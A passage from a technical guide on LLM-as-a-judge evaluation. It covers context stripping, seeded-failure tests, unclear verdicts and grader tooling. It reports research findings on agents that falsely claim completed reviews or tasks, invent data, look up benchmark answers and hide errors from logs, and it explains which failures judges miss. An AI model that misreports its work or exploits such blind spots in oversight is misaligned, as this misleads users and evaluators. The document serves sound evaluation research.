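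*McNemar's test* shows whether the difference between b and c is larger than chance would explain. It ignores the records where both versions are right or both are wrong:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose the evaluator tests the alcohol rule on 200 dinner conversations and finds b = 18 and c = 6. Then χ² = 12² / 24 = 6. Values above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the rule made no difference, so the judge probably does better with it. When b + c is small, an exact calculation is better. In the speech study, the most favourable possibility for the transcript is that three verdicts changed and all three got worse without it. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way 25% of the time.

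The evaluator should also compare the miss rate and the false alarm rate between the two versions, because an item can improve overall accuracy while causing the judge to pass more real failures. When comparing models, the evaluator needs these rates for each model separately. An item that makes the judge equally lenient towards both models may not change their ranking, but an item that helps only one model can change which one wins.

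Swapping model names is more informative than removing them. The judge grades each record once under each model's name, and any consistent difference in the grades comes from the name. Swapping is harder with an interviewer's turns. johnsonjamesk suggests keeping the candidate's words and rewriting the interviewer's to remove the hints, but a reply like "yes, absolutely" makes little sense if the rewrite removes the question it answered. A person should check that each rewritten conversation is still coherent before the judge grades it.

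## Failures that leave no trace in what the judge sees

A judge that sees only the tart recipe cannot know about the peanut allergy, however capable it is. The same is true of any failure when stripping the context removes all evidence of it, so stripping limits the share of failures that any judge can catch. Readers cannot tell from the verdicts that anything is missing.

### The limit on any judge

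Suppose T₁ is a record with a failure, T₂ is a sound record, and stripping turns both into the same view v:

s(T₁) = s(T₂) = v

The judge receives v and the rubric in both cases, so it catches the failure exactly as often as it wrongly flags the sound record.

Call a failure *invisible* if a sound record could just as well have produced the same view, and let h be the share of failures that are invisible. A judge that doesn't guess can catch at most 1 − h of the failures. More generally, if the judge catches a share d of the visible failures and flags a share g of the records that look sound, it catches this share of all failures:

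(1 − h)d + hg

With h = 0.4, even a judge that catches every visible failure catches only 60% of all failures. To reach 80%, it would need g = 0.5, which means flagging half of the sound records that look the same as the hidden failures.

A failure can be invisible to a judge even if it changes the text. If a medical agent reports a potassium level of 4.3 when the laboratory system returned 3.4, a judge without the laboratory result has no reason to doubt either number.

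The model under test can also remove information from what the judge sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses an example in which an agent installs software and can keep error messages out of the log. An empty log could then mean either that the installation ran without errors or that the agent hid one, and a human evaluator can only estimate how likely each is.

A judge can avoid the limit if it can look things up. As *trajectory-judge* points out, the argument doesn't cover judges with access to tools, retrieval or the state of the environment.

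### What each cut can hide

Different failures need different parts of the record:

| Failure | What the judge needs to see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicting an earlier turn | The earlier conversation | An assistant states a fact in turn 2 and contradicts it in turn 5 |
| Inventing a source or a figure | Retrieved documents and tool results | An airline agent makes up prices and confirmation numbers |
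| Claiming a step never taken | Tool calls | A coding agent says it reviewed every file but never opened some of them |
| Breaking a system-prompt rule | The system prompt | The dinner assistant puts rum in the tart |
| Causing a side effect | Tool calls or the final state of the environment | An agent charges a customer more than double the correct amount |
| Reaching a right answer by a forbidden route | The steps the agent took | A web agent looks up the answers in the benchmark's own dataset |

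The contradiction is a type of flaw that *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) planted in test conversations. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found the invented prices in an airline benchmark. The unopened files come from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026). The overcharged customer and the looked-up answers are among the cases collected from published evaluations in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

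Which failures the judge can't see depends on what it is shown. By default, Inspect shows it the original input and the final answer, which can hide all six types of failure. Scout's default view mainly hides violations of system-prompt rules, though splitting a long transcript can hide other failures. Removing an agent's reasoning hides one more kind of problem. Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators but then answers honestly produces the same outcome as one that never considered it.

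### How a 20% failure rate becomes 13%

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 records are failures, and 80 of those failures are invisible to the judge. The judge flags 90% of the visible failures and 2.5% of the records that look sound, including the invisible failures.

| Records | Number | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failures | 120 | 90% | 108 |
| Invisible failures | 80 | 2.5% | 2 |
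| Sound records | 800 | 2.5% | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 13% | 130 |

The judge reports a failure rate of 13% when the true rate is 20%. It passed 90 failures, a miss rate of 45%, but its 20 false alarms partly offset them, so the gap between the two rates understates its errors.

A stronger judge would help very little. Even if it caught every visible failure, it would find only 12 more, and the reported rate would rise to 14.2%. Restoring the missing material could help much more. If the judge then caught 90% of all 200 failures at the same false alarm rate, its miss rate would fall from 45% to 10%. This assumes the longer input doesn't make the judge less accurate.

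A correct total isn't enough either, because the judge can still flag the wrong records. A stricter judge that flagged about 10.5% of the sound-looking records would report the correct 20%, but it would still pass about 84 failures and flag about 84 sound records. Correcting the 13% properly requires labels from people who have read the full record, which a later section covers.

The error can also change which model looks best. With this judge, the reported rate depends only on v, the share of all records that contain a visible failure:

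reported rate = 0.9v + 0.025(1 − v) = 0.025 + 0.875v

Model A in the next table is the example above. Model B fails as often as Model A, but the judge can't see most of its failures. Model C fails half as often, but the judge can see nearly all of its failures.

| Model | Failures per 1,000 | Of which invisible | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 80 | 13.0% |
| B | 200 | 160 | 6.0% |
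| C | 100 | 10 | 10.4% |

Model B comes out ahead of Model C despite failing twice as often.

Something like this happened when Cao and colleagues rescored agents on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The benchmark's own score mostly depends on whether the task ended in the right state, such as the correct entries in the database. By that score, Mistral Large 3 succeeded on 68% of the retail tasks and Kimi K2 Thinking on 61%. They then gave a GPT-5 judge the full transcripts and the company's policy, and counted a success only if the agent had also followed the policy, reported the policy and the data accurately, done what it claimed to have done, and respected the user's wishes and questions. Mistral's success rate fell to 16% and Kimi's to 27%.

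The reversal is probably real. A manual check of 150 of the judge's findings confirmed 89.3% of them, and an error rate of around 10% wouldn't explain the gap. But the new score is very strict. An agent that misstates a minor rule fails just like one that makes a forbidden refund, so the 16% doesn't mean that Mistral caused harm in the rest of its runs.

The models also failed in different ways. On the airline tasks, invented or misreported data made up 28% of the violations in Mistral's apparent successes, but only 5% of those in GPT-5's. Withholding tool results from the judge would therefore hide a larger share of Mistral's failures than of GPT-5's.

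### Judges that catch failures by luck

A judge can have a respectable detection rate on failures it cannot see. *trajectory-judge* shows this with a simulated support desk, where the correct procedure is known and software can plant one fault at a time. Four of its six fault types leave the agent's final reply unchanged. For example, an agent issues a refund without checking whether the customer is eligible, then sends the same message it would have sent after checking.

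A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often. The rates differed between types because the software had planted them in different situations. For example, the judge flagged 13 of 17 fault-free full-price refunds, so it also flagged many of the faults planted in refunds.

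The remedy is to pair each faulty run with the sound run it came from and subtract:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their sound originals flagged

A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means the fault made no difference to the verdicts. For the four hidden types, the value was 0. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 sound runs.

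In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) used the same method on agents that look up laboratory results and place orders in a simulated health-record system. Six open-weight judges graded 416 faulty runs and the sound runs they were based on, seeing different amounts of the record. The table shows the results when the judges were instructed to check each step.

| Judge's view | Paired discrimination, final answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, final answer changed | False alarm rate |
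|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Plus tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Plus the system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The faults that changed the answer were no easier to detect from the answer alone. Many were wrong values, like the potassium level above. Showing the judges the tool calls didn't help much, because a request for a laboratory result doesn't contain the result. The judges could recognise a wrong value only when they could compare it with the system's response. Adding the agent's reasoning made them worse at this.

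The last column suggests that stripping context can also cause false alarms. These judges flagged more than half of the correct runs when they had little evidence, and the false alarms mostly disappeared when they could see what the system had returned. So a stripped view doesn't always make a judge lenient. The worked example assumes a judge that passes whatever looks sound, but a judge that flags runs for lack of evidence may report too many failures and still be unable to find the real ones.

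The miss rate alone can mislead, as the twelve most dangerous errors in Ghafouri's study show. These errors, such as a tenfold overdose, could have caused permanent harm or death, and all were of types that leave the final answer unchanged. Judges that saw only the final answer and had a general instruction to assess the run missed just 11% of them, but they did so by flagging a great many runs, including sound ones.

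### Steps that never happened

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether LLM judges pass an agent that never opened a file it needed. The closest case is Ghafouri's study, which deleted a required laboratory check from 38 runs but kept the order that depended on it. The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38. That grader uses software rules rather than an LLM, but it examines only the orders, so it can't detect the missing check, and neither could an LLM judge that saw only the orders.

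Smyth and colleagues measured how often agents' reviews could lead a judge to make this mistake. They asked twelve models to review collections of files that fitted in the models' context windows, and used the tool calls to identify which files each agent opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed its review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

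The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. A judge that read only the final report could not have told a true claim of completeness from a false one.

The study's own judge didn't read the transcripts either. It could check the claim from the agent's report and a software-generated list of the files whose contents had and hadn't reached the agent. An evaluator who knows which fact a stripped view would hide can often compute that fact and add it in a few lines, which gives the judge much less to read than the whole transcript would.

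Restoring the evidence doesn't guarantee that the judge will use it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents that claimed to have completed a task when the database showed otherwise. Five judges assessed the transcripts under five conditions, two of which removed some or all of the agent's messages. A further test added the correct task specification to the prompt. Advani measured the chance that a judge would find a randomly chosen false claim more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing would give 50%, and no combination exceeded 65%.

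Confident language seems to have misled the judges, who were more likely to believe that a task was complete when the agent used phrases like "successfully" or "all set". The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. Still, an evaluator should not assume that a judge will catch 90% of the failures visible to it.

### Grading the product or the path

Anthropic's guide has a good example of why it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the steps it took. Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution. (An airline might take a different view of the loophole.)

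Checks on the path can also invent failures. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, describe a run in which a customer asked an airline agent to find and cancel duplicate bookings. The agent cancelled the right two flights and got a perfect score from the benchmark. A tool called AgentPex, which extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks the transcript against them, found several violations:

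- The agent wrote to the customer in the same message as a tool call, which its instructions prohibited.
- It remarked that the new itinerary "makes more sense", although it was not supposed to give subjective comments.
- It didn't look up the bookings again to confirm that the cancellations had worked.

For the third item, AgentPex marked the agent down for departing from a plan that AgentPex itself had generated, not for breaking a rule. Checking the cancellations would have been sensible, but an agent that skips a step in another system's plan hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. Anthropic warns that this kind of grading is brittle.

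Grading only the product stops working when there is a rule about how the agent must do the task, such as verifying a customer's identity before paying a refund. It also stops working when the agent can do damage that the product doesn't show. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails because of a syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the code. Both get a zero, even though only the deletion is dangerous.

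The third case is when the evaluation uses the answer as evidence of ability. An agent that fixes a bug by copying the official fix from the project's history has produced a correct fix, and a user might be happy with it. But its score is weak evidence that it could fix a bug nobody has fixed before.

The sample grader for a refund task in Anthropic's guide checks that the ticket was resolved, and also that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100. A grader can therefore enforce the few constraints that matter and let the agent choose its other steps. The judge has to see the steps those constraints cover but may not need to see others.

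### When context changes the winner

In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), Malaviya, Chang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tested how much a verdict depends on what the evaluator knows about the user. They started with 1,881 questions that left out something important, such as "Is coffee good for you?", and had language models write follow-up questions and answers to fill the gaps, for instance that the user has hypertension. An answer praising coffee might suit most people but be bad advice for this user, and an evaluator without the follow-up can't see the problem.

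In one comparison, evaluators judged the same pairs of answers with and without this context. The models that wrote the answers had never seen it. Each cell gives the percentage of wins for the first and second model, and the rest are ties.

| Models compared | LLM judges, no context | LLM judges, with context | People, no context | People, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39–53 | 54–46 | 40–49 | 41–51 |
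| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 47–47 | 45–55 | 59–38 | 46–36 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 55–39 | 47–53 | 39–54 | 37–50 |

Context reversed the LLM judges' preference in two of the three model pairs and turned a near-tie into a clear win in the third. It never changed which model people preferred. With context, the LLM judges agreed with one another more often, by 8 to 11 percentage points, but they didn't agree with people more often overall. Context made their preference match people's on Gemma and Jamba, but moved it further from people's on GPT-4o and Gemini.

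The human results cover only 100 questions per pair, so small shifts in them could be due to chance. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that LLM judges explicitly check whether an answer meets each condition, which magnifies small differences, while people more often call a tie.

In another comparison, both the answering models and the judges received the context. This is closer to an ordinary evaluation in which the judge sees what the model saw. GPT-4o beat Gemini 68–32 with LLM judges and 53–33 with human judges, whereas it had lost with both when neither the models nor the judges had context. But the answers changed along with what the judges saw, so the reversal can't be attributed to the judges' context alone.

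The experiments are good evidence that context can decide which model wins. They are weaker evidence about the effect of removing context from what the judge sees, because the context was invented for the test rather than taken from a real record. When only the evaluators had this context, a low score meant that the answer happened to suit the imagined user badly, not that the model had ignored context it had been given.

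### Why rankings can stay stable

The abstract of *RankJudge* reports that rankings are "stable under partial observability", which refers to ranking the judges from only some of their verdicts. Tang and colleagues recalculated the ranking from random subsets of the verdicts, and even 10% of them gave nearly the same order (a rank correlation above 0.95). Every judge saw both conversations of a pair in full, so this result doesn't show what happens when judges see less of a conversation.

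The benchmark is a useful example of how to plant failures. Each item is a pair of conversations about the same document, one of which has a single flaw in one turn. There are seven types of flaw, including contradicting an earlier turn, forgetting an early instruction and inventing an answer that the document doesn't contain. To get credit, a judge has to pick the better conversation, name the flawed turn and identify the type of flaw, so it rarely gets credit by guessing. Tang and colleagues ranked 21 judges this way.

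A ranking of judges can be stable even when all of them miss the same failures, because a flaw that no judge can detect doesn't help separate good judges from bad ones. For this reason, Tang and colleagues dropped the pairs that all 21 judges got right or all 21 got wrong, which removed 118 of the 821 pairs. This is reasonable for ranking judges, especially since a pair that all 21 get wrong may be mislabelled, but the ranking then can't reveal a weakness that all the judges share.

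Rankings of the models under test can be stable for a similar reason. Suppose three models fail in 10%, 20% and 30% of records, and 40% of each model's failures are invisible. The judge from the worked example would report about 8%, 13% and 18%. The order is correct and would probably stay the same with more records or a random half of the verdicts, but the judge has still missed nearly half of the failures. The order becomes unreliable when the invisible share differs between models, as it did for Models B and C. Rerunning the analysis on part of the data won't reveal this, because the judge can't see those failures in any subset.

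### The seeded-failure test

An evaluator can find out what a view hides by planting failures in sound records and checking which ones the judge can still detect. The procedure combines steps from *trajectory-judge*, Ghafouri's study and the other work above:

1. **Collect sound records.** People should check them against the full record, since an unnoticed failure in an original would spoil the comparison. Include records from every model or condition in the evaluation.
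2. **Plant one failure in each copy.** Cover every type in the table of invisible failures that matters to the evaluation. Vary the position too, by placing the evidence early, in the middle and late.
3. **Repair what follows.** If the edit changes a tool call, run the call again so that the result fits. Otherwise the judge may notice the inconsistency instead of the failure.
4. **Check each planted failure.** Give a person or a strong model only the relevant passages and ask whether there is a failure. Smyth and colleagues did this for their planted defects, and also checked that the problem disappeared when they removed the defect.
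5. **Add some harmless edits.** Ghafouri reordered fields and added trailing zeros to numbers, for example. A judge that flags these is reacting to changes that don't matter.
6. **Strip each copy and its original, and compare the results.** If the two views are identical, the failure is invisible and there's no need to run the judge. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) does this with hashes, short codes computed from a text that are almost certain to differ if the text does. In each of its five test cases, five different faults had five different hashes in the full record and a single shared hash in a reduced view.
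7. **Run the judge on the full record and on the stripped view, for copies and originals alike.** Use the same rubric and settings, and show the judge one record at a time. A judge that sees a copy next to its original can simply look for the difference.
8. **Compare the miss rates by type and position.** Report the paired discrimination next to each one, so that a judge gets no credit for flagging everything.

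In the dinner conversation, the evaluator could put the allergy message five, twenty or forty messages before the recipe. A judge that sees only the last ten messages could catch the peanuts only in the version with a gap of five. It can't catch the rum in any version, because the rule against alcohol is in the system prompt.

Comparing the two views shows what to fix. If the judge catches a type of failure in the full record but not in the stripped view, the evaluator should restore the missing material or add the relevant fact. If it misses the failure in both, the problem lies with the judge or its instructions. *trajectory-judge* has an example of each. Its judge needed the steps to detect a skipped eligibility check. But when the agent's reply ended with an invented claim, such as that it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record, the judge usually missed it even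 with every step in view. It caught one of the four invented sentences every time and the other three once in 42 attempts.

A judge's instructions can affect whether it catches a fault even when it sees the evidence. When the judge in *trajectory-judge* saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, its paired discrimination on the hidden faults was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when it was told to check each step. The evaluator should keep the instructions the same when comparing views, then try different instructions on the view that works best.

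If a judge misses none of 30 planted failures of one type, its real miss rate for that type could still be almost 10%. Planting 30 failures of each of six types at each of three positions already takes 540 edited records, so it makes sense to start with the types that would do the most damage.

Planted failures may also be easier to catch than real ones. In *trajectory-judge*, the judge that checked each step flagged 44 of 50 runs in which the software made the agent stop too early. When a language model controlled the agent, 13 of 60 runs stopped too early, and the same judge flagged only 6 of them. The seven it passed all ended with a reply that sounded like a proper resolution, and none of the planted failures did. The judge that saw only the reply flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the 47 runs that had passed the software's checks.

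The test therefore estimates how well the judge detects each type of failure, but not how common each type is. Hiding every system-prompt violation from the judge does little harm if the model almost never breaks those rules. To estimate h for the real records, people have to read a sample of them in full.

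## What to do with unclear verdicts

Even with a good rubric, a judge may answer "unknown", refuse, or write something the software can't read, and a panel of judges may split. Many evaluations drop these records without reporting it. That can shift the score by several points, and it discards evidence about what is wrong with the evaluation.

### Six causes and their remedies

| Cause | Example from the dinner conversation | Remedy |
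|---|---|---|
| Evidence missing from the judge's view | The judge sees the tart but not what the guests can't eat | Show more of the record, or put the missing fact in the question |
| Unclear rubric | The company forbids alcohol, and the recipe uses vanilla extract, which contains some | Decide the case, add it to the rubric and regrade |
| Informed people differ | The chocolate may contain traces of peanut, and the assistant warns the user | Record the disagreement |
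| Split panel | One judge passes the tart, one fails it and one answers "unknown" | Find out which other cause is behind the split |
| Refusal by the judge | The judge won't discuss a recipe with alcohol | Try another judge, then a person |
| Unreadable output | The judge's reply stops before the verdict | Retry with a reminder of the format |

More context helps with only some unclear verdicts. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls a task ambiguous if it gives too little context to work out what a speaker meant, and vague if it depends on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". A judge can resolve ambiguity by reading more of the conversation, but it can't settle whether vanilla extract counts as alcohol that way, because the answer depends on how "alcohol" is defined.

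An evaluator can look for the cause of an unclear verdict by first giving the judge the full record. If the judge then reaches a clear verdict, the short view probably lacked evidence. If the verdict is still unclear, two people can grade the record independently. Anthropic describes a good task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If the two people disagree because they read the rubric differently, the rubric needs revision. If they read it the same way and still disagree, the disagreement is real and should be reported in the results.

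A split between judges can also be noise. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes four patches that made the same effective change to a program's settings and changed nothing else. The judge gave three of them 0.76 and the fourth 0.24. Rerunning each judge a few times shows whether a split reflects a consistent difference between the judges or variation in each judge's own scores.

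Software can also create unclear verdicts. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026) examined 33 cases in which a fact-checking system had reached no decision even though the judge had the relevant passage. The judge had abstained in 15 of them, and a validation rule had overridden its decision in the other 18. The final results made the judge seem to abstain too often, and the researchers found the cause only by recording the verdict before and after validation. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly recommends that when software can't verify a judge's quotation, the failure should be counted as a system error and the student should lose no points.

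### Letting the judge answer "Unknown"

A judge that must answer yes or no will guess when it lacks evidence, and the guess looks like any other verdict in the results. The direction of the guess depends on the judge and the prompt. In Ghafouri's study of clinical agents, judges that saw only the task and the final answer flagged more than half of the correct runs. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025), a method for training models, uses a grading prompt that requires the judge to answer "No" when the evidence is "ambiguous or insufficient". This rule may suit a training method that should reward only clear successes. In an evaluation, it would count the judge's missing context as a failure by the model under test.

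Anthropic advises giving the judge an alternative to guessing, such as an instruction to return "Unknown" when it doesn't have enough information. This is mainly to stop the judge from making things up, but "Unknown" verdicts also help find gaps in the judge's context. If a third of the verdicts on one question are "Unknown", the context probably lacks information needed to answer it.

A clear verdict doesn't show that the judge had enough context, because models often reach conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. In *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026), models investigated incidents such as aircraft accidents. Gemini 3.8 Flash found the reference cause in 84% of cases, but also settled on a cause in 17 of 41 cases that the official reports had left undetermined. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking* (2026) cites earlier work in which large models tended to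 give wrong answers rather than abstain when the context was insufficient.

A judge that sees only the tart recipe may also fail to detect that anything is missing, so the instruction works better if it specifies the evidence the judge needs: "If you can't see what the guests are unable to eat, answer Unknown."

Too many "Unknown" answers are also a problem. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a grading framework with a CANNOT_ASSESS verdict. Its default prompt tells the judge to use this verdict rarely, for example when an attachment is missing or the text is garbled, and not when it can make a reasonable inference. This discourages lazy use of the verdict, but it could also encourage a judge to infer that none of the guests has an allergy.

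The evaluator can test the wording on records with known verdicts. The judge grades each record twice, once intact and once with the deciding passage removed. It should answer "Unknown" rarely when the passage is present and often when it is missing. A larger judge still needs this test. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise*, judges with 27 and 122 billion parameters abstained on more of the claims with a definite answer than a judge with 9 billion did, although nobody had checked whether the evidence for each claim was sufficient.

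### How Inspect and Scout handle missing grades

If an evaluator gives Inspect several grader models, a grade wins only when more than half of the panel returns it. According to UK AISI, a judge with an unreadable grade withholds its vote, but the threshold stays the same. A panel of three therefore always needs two matching grades:

| Grades from three judges | Result |
|---|---|
| Pass, pass, fail | Pass |
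| Pass, pass, unreadable | Pass |
| Pass, fail, unreadable | No grade |
| Pass, unreadable, unreadable | No grade |

Inspect previously used the most common grade, and evaluators can restore this rule with `reducer="mode"`. Under this rule, if the grades are one pass, one failure and one unreadable, the result could depend on the order in which the evaluator listed the models.

Suppose each judge on a three-judge panel gives an unreadable grade 5% of the time, independently of the others. The panel then loses exactly one grade on about 13.5% of records (3 × 0.05 × 0.95²) and two or more on about 0.7%. If the remaining two judges disagree on a fifth of the records that lost one grade, about 3.4% of all records (0.135 × 0.2 + 0.007) end up without a grade. The two judges disagreed on most of these, so the ungraded records are harder than average.

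A clear majority can also hide disagreement among the judges. Inspect stores the individual votes in the score's metadata, so an evaluator can look up every two-to-one result. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes a `collect` setting that keeps the judges' ratings as a list, so Inspect can measure their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

Records without a grade don't count towards the metrics. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four records: one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one unreadable grade. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, based only on the two graded records. It also reports the number of scored and unscored records, but these counts can hide missing grades when each record is run more than once. If a record is correct in one run and has no grade in another, the default averaging gives it a full score and counts it as scored.

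Inspect treats failures by the model under test differently from unreadable grades. It normally scores an empty reply or a detected refusal as zero and keeps it in the total. This makes sense because a refusal is part of the model's behavior, while an unreadable grade gives no information about the model.

Inspect's built-in graders don't retry after an unreadable grade, but Scout does. Meridian Labs notes that since version 0.4.20, Scout has retried with feedback on the format when it can't parse an answer. Retrying works well for formatting mistakes but not for "Unknown", because asking until the judge picks a side brings back the forced guess.

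Meridian Labs' documentation gives an example in which the question is whether the model knew it was being evaluated, and "YES" scores 1, "NO" scores 0 and "UNSURE" scores 0.5. The 0.5 is not a default, so evaluators can choose another value.

Scout's scanners can also serve as scorers in Inspect, where a missing answer can be scored as a pass. If a scanner returns an explanation but no value, Scout records NOANSWER, which Inspect counts as zero by default. For a question like "Did the assistant break a rule?", where yes scores one, a missing answer would then get the same score as "no".

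### What the scoring rule does to the result

Suppose a judge grades 100 records and returns 70 passes, 18 failures and 12 unclear verdicts. The pass rate depends on how the evaluator counts the 12:

| Treatment of unclear verdicts | Calculation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 70 / 88 | 79.5% |
| Count them as failures | 70 / 100 | 70% |
| Give them half credit | (70 + 6) / 100 | 76% |
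| Count them as passes | (70 + 12) / 100 | 82% |

An evaluator can choose how to count unclear verdicts without noticing. If a model passes 70% of the tests, fails 18% and gets unclear verdicts on the other 12%, reporting only the failure rate counts the unclear verdicts as passes, while reporting only the pass rate counts them as failures. Autorubric makes the choice explicit, with settings to skip a criterion the judge can't assess (the default), score it as zero, give partial credit or treat it as a failure.

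Excluding unclear verdicts seems neutral, but it assumes that the unclear records would have passed as often as the clear ones. Let u be the share of unclear verdicts, p₁ the pass rate among clear records and p₂ the true pass rate among unclear ones. Exclusion then overstates the pass rate by:

u(p₁ − p₂)

If only 40% of the 12 unclear records should pass, the error is 0.12 × (0.795 − 0.40), or 4.7 percentage points, and the true pass rate is 74.8%.

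Unclear verdicts tend to cluster, so the two pass rates probably differ. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise*, at least seven of ten judges abstained on each of 26 claims. Long records are more likely to overflow the judge's context window, and a judge may refuse to grade the very harmful material that a safety test is about.

Correcting for length removes only part of the bias. Suppose the 100 records break down like this:

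| Records | Pass | Fail | Unclear | Pass rate among clear records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 short | 50 | 8 | 2 | 86% |
| 40 long | 20 | 10 | 10 | 67% |

If the unclear records in each group pass at the same rate as the clear ones, the overall pass rate is 78.4%, barely below the 79.5% found by excluding the unclear records. But the ten long records may be unclear because they are harder than the other long ones, and adjusting for length would not show that.

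It's safer to report all three counts and the range from 70% to 82%. The range covers every way the 12 unclear records could turn out, provided the clear verdicts are correct. It doesn't include the uncertainty from testing only 100 records. If a single figure is necessary, the evaluator should choose the rule for counting unclear records before seeing the results.

The range matters most when comparing models. Suppose a second model gets 76 passes, 22 failures and 2 unclear verdicts. The first model leads by 79.5% to 77.6% if we exclude unclear verdicts, but counting them as failures puts the second ahead by 76% to 70%. The first model's range is 70–82% and the second's is 76–78%, so these verdicts aren't enough to tell which model is better. Resolving the first model's 12 unclear records would probably be enough.

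### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Some records remain unclear even to people who have read everything. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies *rating indeterminacy*, where more than one rating of the same item can be correct. It compares *forced choice*, where a rater picks one option, with a *response set*, where the rater picks every option they find reasonable.

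Suppose ten people grade the tart with traces of peanut. Four would accept only a pass, and six would accept either verdict. If those six all choose "fail" when forced to pick, the count is four passes to six failures, and a judge that passes the tart is marked wrong even though all ten people would accept that verdict. The count would be the same if the six accepted only a failure, but then the judge would disagree with most people.

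Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't separate these cases, even if raters never make mistakes, unless there is an option for each combination of answers. For a yes-or-no question, adding "Maybe" is enough if raters are told to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. In their simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

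They also compared five judges on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The raters could pick only one answer per comment, so the researchers had to assume how often someone who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed 30%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on the usual agreement measure, but its decisions to allow or suppress a comment matched the raters' only 55% of the time. Mistral Small, the best judge, matched them 84% of the time, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 34% worse.

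That result depends heavily on the assumption. At 20% or less, the usual measure picked the best judge. At zero, one of the measures based on response sets picked Mistral Small, which matched only 6% of the decisions, compared with 61% for Sonnet. As well as collecting better ratings, the evaluator should therefore compare judges on the decision they will be used for, such as whether a record passes.

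*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the final version of the study, extends the work to 11 rating tasks and nine models. Judges selected by forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected by the researchers' own method. The typical gap was smaller, but the result shows that the problem isn't confined to toxicity.

### Escalating unclear cases

An evaluator can grade a short view of every record first, then send only the unclear cases to a judge or person with the full record. Suppose a short view takes 1,000 tokens and a full record takes 10,000. If 12 of 100 records are unclear, the two stages take 220,000 tokens, compared with a million for grading every record in full. If five of those 12 then pass, six fail and one stays unclear, the range for the pass rate narrows from 70–82% to 75–76%.

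The judge's confidence can also trigger escalation. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a method for comparisons between two answers. A cheap judge gives a verdict only if its confidence reaches a threshold λ. Otherwise the item goes to a stronger judge, and if no judge is confident enough, the item gets no verdict. The method aims for this guarantee:

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

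Here α is the rate of disagreement the evaluator will tolerate. To set λ, the researchers used a few hundred items with human labels, usually 500. They started with a very strict threshold and lowered it in steps, stopping before the disagreement rate could plausibly exceed α. The margin for chance matters because a judge that disagrees with people on 20 of 200 items has an observed rate of 10%, but its true rate could easily be 13%.

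The method also needs a good measure of confidence, and the judge's own stated confidence is a poor one. On one dataset, GPT-4 Turbo stated higher confidence for a correct verdict than for a wrong one only 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Jung and colleagues instead prompted the model several times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and used the agreement among the verdicts as the measure of confidence. This raised the figure to 72%.

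In tests on conversations from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every item. A cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, with a target of 85% agreement, judged 63.2% of the items and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. The cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every item when it used five simulated people per judgment, and about two-thirds as much when it used one.

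The abstentions seem sensible, because people agreed with one another less on the items that got no verdict (0.815) than on the rest (0.902). But the guarantee doesn't cover those items, and it applies to overall agreement, not the miss rate.

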